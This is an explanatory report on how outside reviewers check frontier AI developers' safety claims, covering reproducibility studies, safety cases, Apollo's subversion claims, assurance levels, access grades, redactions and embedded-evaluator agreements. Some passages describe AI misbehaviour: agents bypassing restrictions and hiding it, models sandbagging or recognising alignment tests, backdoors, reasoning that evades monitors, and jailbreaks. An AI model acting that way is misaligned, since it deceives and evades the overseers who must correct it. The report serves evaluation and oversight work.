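*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric for reproducibility to assess 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the relevant context of the evaluation.

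The study is a proof of concept, and its numbers are rough. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything developers publish, the true share of checkable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The rubric was also made for this study, and a stricter or looser one would give a different figure. Chaudhury measured whether outsiders could check the claims from public material, so the other 79% may well be true. A reviewer with inside access could get the missing context and probably the missing procedure too. But if a claim is ambiguous, the developer has to decide what it means before anyone can check it.

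In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined a larger sample of 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies used different scales and documents, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found that readers could confirm only a minority of claims.

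The claims that are hardest to check may also be the most important. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, argues that reproducibility failures are concentrated in the claims with the greatest consequences. The claims it lists include that a model hasn't crossed a danger threshold, that safeguards are adequate, and that testing was sufficient to justify a release.

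### Safety cases

Release decisions rarely depend on a single claim. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It consists of a main claim, sub-claims that together are supposed to establish it, and evidence for each sub-claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for other dangerous technologies, and some AI developers now write them for their models.

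Suppose a developer wants to argue that its staff can safely use version 4.1 inside the company. The safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely bypasses restrictions | The test of 1,000 tasks |
| A monitoring program detects most bypasses | A trial with deliberately planted bypasses |
| The agent's account can't reach customer data | Access settings and an attempted break-in |
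| Staff respond to an alarm within an hour | Records of past alarms and unannounced drills |

A reviewer can challenge this case by showing that the evidence for a sub-claim is weak, or that the agent could be unsafe even if all four sub-claims are true. For example, the agent might do serious damage in the hour before anyone responds. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include that the developer has considered all the important threats, that its test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities.

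Small doubts also add up. If the main claim needs all four sub-claims and a reviewer is 90% confident in each, confidence that all four are true could be as low as 60%. Some sub-claims can back each other up. If the agent bypasses restrictions in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses a tenth of bypasses, only one task in 1,000 ends in an undetected bypass. But that calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated, and an agent capable enough to get around a restriction may also be good at hiding the bypass.

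### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research builds its reviews around named claims of this kind, which its staff then try to verify or falsify. In its 2026 assessment at OpenAI, which covers only models, periods and questions agreed with the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), the subject is subversion, or models covertly working against their developer's intentions. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, the four claims are:

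1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One counterexample could refute any of the first three claims. A reviewer might find a training task that rewarded the model for deceiving its overseers, provoke subversion in a test, or discover an attempt in the logs of internal use. Confirming the claims is much harder, because a reviewer who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if models can plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, clean logs are weak evidence that they haven't tried.

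The first claim is necessary because tests of a finished model may reveal little. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint (the saved copy that a developer releases) will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants third parties to examine the training, including intermediate checkpoints, the rewards the model received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

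An earlier Apollo test illustrates the problem with the second claim. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, and checked whether the model would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The test therefore gives some reassurance about the model's answers, but less about how it would act when it believes nobody is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they can examine models' internal workings.

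Apollo's claims are far more precise than most of the language in system cards, but some of their terms need to be defined before anyone can check them. Reviewers have to decide what counts as a "strong" evaluation, and whether "detectable" means detectable by OpenAI's current monitors or by an expert with unlimited time. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions along with its methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

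### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures confidence in the conclusion rather than the safety of the company, so reviewers could reach a high AAL and still conclude that the safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length of review | Estimated cost | When the authors thought it could be ready |
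|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

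At AAL-1, reviewers examine one system. They test several versions of it, sometimes with safety filters off, and they read selected documents and interview key staff. They could run the 1,000 tasks in the example and would probably notice if the agent constantly ignored restrictions. But they would have to trust the company's written statements about how it trained the model, and they couldn't detect deliberate concealment. Such a review wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

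At AAL-2, reviewers also examine the company's practices. They repeat a sample of its internal tests, read records of release decisions, interview staff in several departments, and verify most or all of any safety case. They also compare statistical patterns in the model's output to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. Reviewers still assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

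At AAL-3, reviewers may examine any system, process or decision, with full access to the models' internals. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and directly verify every material part of the safety case. They assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. The paper describes this level as very difficult today, partly because ruling out undisclosed training requires a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. It also recommends that somebody other than the company pay for the audit, and that an oversight body inspect the reviewers' work.

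AAL-4 assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, verify the hardware, and destroy samples of it to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The remaining assumptions are mainly that nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. This level is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The paper calls it infeasible today because it needs verification technology that isn't ready and probably government involvement.

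For now, the authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

### Risks the developer never mentioned

Critics of claim-based review object that it lets the developer choose what gets checked. A company could make ten precise claims about its public chatbot and pass on all of them, while an internal agent with much broader permissions went unexamined. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. Precision may make the problem worse, because developers have a reason to publish the claims that are easiest to confirm. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) go further in *Don't Trust the Process* and argue that verifiability can undermine accountability.

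None of the four assessments in OpenAI's programme addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to thezvi, who considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that conversations with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. A reviewer who only tests claims from a list has less reason to have those conversations.

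Brundage and colleagues reply that reviewers should both verify a company's claims and evaluate the company against criteria it didn't choose, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction. Reviewers should also be able to choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something worrying. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI. It can set its own priorities when searching for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed, but only within one large training run.

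This reply depends on good criteria, and the field has no generally accepted set that is detailed enough. The Appia Foundation, described in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. OpenAI helped found it, so a company that reviewers would assess is also helping to shape the criteria. Reviewers who write their own criteria could adjust the pass mark after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour registering questions and pass marks in advance, while keeping some time for unstructured attempts to break the system.

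A developer can also claim that its list is complete, meaning that it has identified every serious way its model could cause harm. A reviewer can refute this claim by finding one that the developer left out. Barnett and Thiergart move toward this kind of claim by demanding that developers justify their threat models.

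## What reviewers may see and what they may publish

Checking Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use requires the logs of that use, which only OpenAI has. The developer therefore decides how much of its record outsiders can test, and it usually has some say over what they publish. Reviewers and developers argued about both access and publication throughout 2026, because evidence about whether a model is safe often also reveals how to build it.

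### Grades of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can give a reviewer: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model has three levels. With black-box access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the reviewer alter the model. The table divides access into finer levels and includes the company's records and staff.

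| What the reviewer gets | A claim the reviewer can now check | What the reviewer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | "Our chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons" | What the model could do without its filters |
| The unreleased model with safeguards off | "The model doesn't know enough to help" | Abilities that the reviewer's prompts didn't draw out |
| Raw reasoning | "The model didn't fail the test on purpose" | Plans that the model never wrote down |
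| Checkpoints and weights | "The model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour" | What in the training caused a behaviour |
| Training data and code | "We never rewarded the model for deceiving its overseers" | Other models that the company trained differently |
| Internal records | "Our agents have caused no serious incidents" | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff | "Nobody overruled the safety team" | Anything that staff are afraid to say |

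A reviewer with access only to the public product has to test the model and its filters together. If the chatbot doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the model may be unable to, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters because somebody may later get around the filter. Such testing also comes too late to affect the release.

To separate the two explanations, reviewers ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the power to switch the filters off. To check a claim about the safeguards, they need the exact configuration that customers will use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) that its testers had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026),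 the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

A model's raw reasoning helps a reviewer interpret a low score. A model that fails a hacking task may have been unable to do it or may have decided not to, and its reasoning sometimes shows which. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

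Grey-box access lets reviewers measure rare behaviour with far fewer queries. Suppose a model has a 0.3% probability of choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. A reviewer who can only ask the question has about a 5% chance of never seeing that answer in 1,000 tries. With grey-box access, the reviewer can read the probability of each answer and see the 0.3% on the first try.

Reviewers with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can retrain the model to draw out abilities that are normally hidden, or search its internals for signs of lying. This access is hard to replace. Charnock and colleagues say that backdoors, secret triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even with the whole training dataset.

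Reviewers can use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour began. If a model starts deceiving testers between two checkpoints, the reviewer needs training data and code to see what the developer rewarded in between. Developers can share these in varying detail. A developer might say only that it excluded papers on certain pathogens, or it might estimate how much of that material got past its filters. If it lets the reviewer search the dataset, the reviewer can check the exclusion directly.

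Internal records let reviewers test the reasoning behind a published conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including a survey of how its staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company (METR, 2026). In its review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but readers had less reason to believe it than the report suggested.

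The records a reviewer receives can leave out important ones. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI but had planned only two. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They then had more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

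Employees can tell reviewers which records exist and explain decisions that nobody wrote down. Reviewers also need enough time to use what they get. The European Union's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most models, but the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. During a longer review, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

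Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a model with a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the reviewer's findings.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI worry a reviewer who works inside one company could take proprietary information to another. Even without copying a file, a reviewer who has watched one developer try three training methods and seen only one work could save a rival months with a casual remark. Charnock and colleagues warn that reviewers could pass on this kind of knowledge unintentionally.

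Some tests also reveal secrets directly. A language model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. A reviewer who collects the full scores from enough queries can work out the length of that list, a basic fact about the model's design. To make this harder, the developer can return only a few scores per query, but this makes the reviewer's measurements less precise.

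Developers can make copying harder by controlling where reviewers work and which devices they use. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

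Company laptops and escorts can't stop reviewers from remembering what they saw, so developers also rely on non-disclosure agreements and limits on where reviewers may work. One measure under discussion in October would stop a reviewer embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A cooling-off period would go further and make the reviewer wait before starting at a rival. This would reduce the number of reviews that the field's few qualified people could complete. A reviewer who spends four months at each company could complete three reviews a year without breaks, but little more than one with six months off after each.

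The companies also discussed having their own employees watch the reviewers work. This would protect secrets, but employees would find it harder to raise concerns with a reviewer in private.

Reviewers have strong reasons of their own to prevent leaks, since a single leak could lead every developer to withdraw access. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output. New staff practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a refusal to answer in other cases would then suggest that it has access.

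METR's security isn't perfect. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public AI models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's confidentiality rules also limit what the public can learn about how developers differ, because the staff who know most about this may not make sweeping comparisons based on what they have seen in private.

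### The September pledges

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said days after Amodei's essay that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies then had to agree on terms with reviewers. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions.

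The early negotiating positions were much more restrictive than the pledges. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar a reviewer from publishing any confidential information without the developer's consent.

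On 15 October, Anthropic announced much broader terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what was removed.

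Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for reviewers, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Reviewers in the middle tier will see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing its review of the company's claims about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once that review is finished.

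Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with it. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers that examiners have over banks.

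### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI gave its first four embedded assessors very different terms. The table compares these terms with the September pledges, using accounts from the newsletter writer Zvi, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones. A dash means none of them gives the term.

| | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Publication rights |
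|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September pledges** | "Employee-like access" | — | — | Key findings "without editorial control" (Anthropic); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) |
| **Apollo** | Whether models covertly work against their developer, for agreed models, periods and questions | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
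| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second review, of monitoring, still under discussion | — | — | — |
| **Transluce** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | — | — | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

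Apollo's team of six can read relevant training code and datasets and send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce, because if a log contains both a trade secret and evidence of subversion, OpenAI can withhold it and truthfully cite the trade secret. Apollo could object only if it knew roughly what the log contained.

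OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a survey of misaligned behaviour that was broader than a review of one training run. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. In October, METR said that outside researchers who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

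If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a dangerous behaviour in an internal model, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. This restriction is awkward because companies may use a powerful model internally for months before they release it. The planned follow-on would add information on how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire appears to be helping OpenAI with research more than checking the company's claims, and Zvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

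### The critics and the three dismissals

None of these agreements gives assessors the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

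OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. Zvi, though critical, called the four organisations good choices and welcomed the programme as a possible step towards something better.

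Altman had not promised a small pilot, though one is a reasonable way to start an unfamiliar kind of review. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention his pledge. Anthropic had given METR far wider access a month earlier, which makes it harder to argue that nobody yet knows how to do this kind of review.

Some of the harshest criticism came from Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They said the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had publicly promised much more. He said that when he asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary, nobody had a good answer.

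The dismissals were about contact with outside reviewers. In September, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an external safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security officers found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with the safety researcher to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

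Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three asked OpenAI's leaders not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for leaving the company's partnerships with outside auditors.

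OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI signed those contracts five weeks later, so the researchers' fear that it would abandon outside review altogether has not come true.

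Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has given no public details of what the researchers allegedly shared. Disappearing messages may have been used to hide a leak or simply for privacy. OpenAI's employees now know that they can lose their jobs over contact with a reviewer, and the three researchers say that people still at the company are unsure what is allowed. Reviewers will learn less from staff who are afraid to talk to them, even if the dismissals were justified.

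The subject of the suspected leak is also hard to classify as either a trade secret or safety information. Developers guard model designs very closely, and Anthropic withholds them from METR too. But Balesni, Korbak and Wang had warned inside OpenAI that new designs might make models more capable and harder to understand or control. Reviewers currently depend on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, Apollo's fourth claim, that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, might no longer be true. A reviewer who knew about the design could warn of this before the company trained the model, instead of having to discover it in testing.

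### Redactions and company attestations

Almost every agreement lets the developer remove some confidential material before publication. Readers can take this into account if they know that something was removed and whether it mattered. The rules vary widely even for one reviewer, as METR's work in 2026 shows.

| METR's work | What the developer could remove | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
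| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information | METR could not independently disclose redactions |
| Report on the Hugging Face incident | Nonpublic information | METR said its conclusions had lost no other important support |
| Report on acceleration at Anthropic | Any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them |
| Embedded work at Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories | METR can dispute redactions in public |

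In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. Since they couldn't disclose redactions, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

A reviewer may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Rules on redaction can't remove this pressure as long as the developer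 decides whether to invite the reviewer back.

A reviewer who has read the unredacted text can at least say whether the missing parts matter. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, stating that the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

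An employee may tell a reviewer something important that appears in no document, and the developer may object to seeing an offhand remark in a public report. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it in a written statement, called a company attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the program was off. A signed confirmation would be better evidence than the engineer's memory, and OpenAI would find it hard to deny later. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI declined because the engineer was right, because the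 engineer was wrong, or because the details are confidential.

Developers also use attestations for facts that a reviewer can't check. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. An attestation like this reveals very little to rivals and gives the company a chance to correct an honest misunderstanding. But it is weak evidence if the company is willing to lie, unless a false attestation carries a serious penalty.

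The exact wording also matters, and readers don't always see it. Lucas Sato of METR listed the specific language of an "assurance checklist" among the material redacted from METR's report on GPT-5. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check the checklist's language for loopholes.

### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

A report that METR published on 5 November 2026 showed the drawbacks of redaction most clearly. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The company gave them data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

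METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

With inside access, METR reached a higher figure than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5, because it included models that the company hadn't released. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which no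 outsider could have established from published documents.

The cause of the speed-up matters more than its size and is much harder for readers to assess. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and it estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. If METR is right, better models will help produce still better ones and the pace could keep rising, but if the speed-up came mainly from a few lucky discoveries, it might soon fade.

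Readers can't weigh these explanations because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore learned that METR had seen no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months and had little confidence in this conclusion, but did not learn the basis for it.

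To make up for this within the limits of its agreement, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), a German repost of METR's summary. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers can fairly trust a careful reviewer to copy a number correctly from a confidential document, but accepting a reviewer's judgement of ambiguous evidence takes much more trust, since another expert might read the same evidence differently. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

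Some of the evidence that remained was among the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A reader who saw only the headline figures could easily give the estimate more weight than METR did.

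Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own.

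The roadmap argument has some merit. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, the danger can rise as competitors learn more about each other's capabilities, and a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would teach rivals more than a test score would. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text a company concerned only with safety would have removed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. That could fill in some of the detail, but Anthropic would again choose what to show. A second outside reviewer could examine the same evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR's estimate of 80%, without revealing to rivals how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up.

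## Checking claims by tests, records and interviews

A reviewer with access to a developer's models, records and staff has to choose a method that suits the claim. The reviewer can test a model to check that it can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and try to bypass the filters around it to check that they block requests for such help. No test of a model can show whether a company follows its own safety framework, so the reviewer has to check this by reading records and questioning staff.

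### What a model can do

The simplest check on a capability claim is to run the developer's test again. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 38% of a set of difficult laboratory questions correctly, and the danger threshold in its framework is 40%. The reviewer gets the questions, exact prompts, settings and scoring rules, and runs the test on the same version of the model. A language model's answers are partly random, so the reviewer has to repeat the test several times to see how much the score varies. If the scores range from 36% to 43%, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold.

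The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) focusing reruns on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. It says reruns often expose mistakes in how the developer ran the test, biased scoring, and models that react strongly to small changes in wording.

A rerun can also repeat the developer's mistake. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the test. A reviewer who copied OpenAI's settings would have reproduced the wrong results, but one who set up the test from a written description might have caught the problem.

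Reviewers also need to check the scoring, because developers often use a second AI model to judge the answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that AI judges may give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers from models made by the same company. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. Reviewers can look for such errors by scoring a sample of answers by hand.

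Even a test that is scored without error can measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon, and hacking puzzles may be a poor measure of the ability to attack real networks. Reviewers therefore write their own tests. New questions also help expose contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the questions or answers. If a model scores 90% on a published test and 60% on new questions of equal difficulty, it probably remembered some of the published answers.

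A claim that a model can't do something also depends on how hard the tester tried to make it succeed. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends a different setup for each kind of claim. To find the limit of a model's ability, reviewers should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A simple setup that makes a comparison fair may understate what both models can do.

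If a model's performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the playbook advises reviewers to report the result as a lower bound. It also recommends estimating the cost of each success. A model that completes a cyberattack in only 2% of attempts could still be dangerous, because at $50 an attempt, a success would cost an average of $2,500, which many criminals could afford.

OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. This is useful because the developer usually knows the model best, but a reviewer who uses only the developer's methods will also miss whatever the developer missed.

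The reviewer has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The reviewer can put the same few hundred questions to the test version and the public product. If one answers 70% correctly and the other 55%, they differ in some way, although the cause could be a filter or a hidden instruction rather than the model. Similar answers make a substitution less likely but can't rule out a subtle one. Matching digital fingerprints of the two model files would be stronger evidence.

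### How well safeguards hold

Testers check a claim about safeguards by trying to get past them as an attacker would. A single success disproves the claim that a filter blocks every dangerous request. How strongly a hundred failed attempts support that claim depends on the testers' skill and how much time they had.

Testers also have to hold whole conversations with the model, because it may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends failing the model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. It also wants testers to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses every question about hacking would get a perfect safety score but be useless to people defending their networks.

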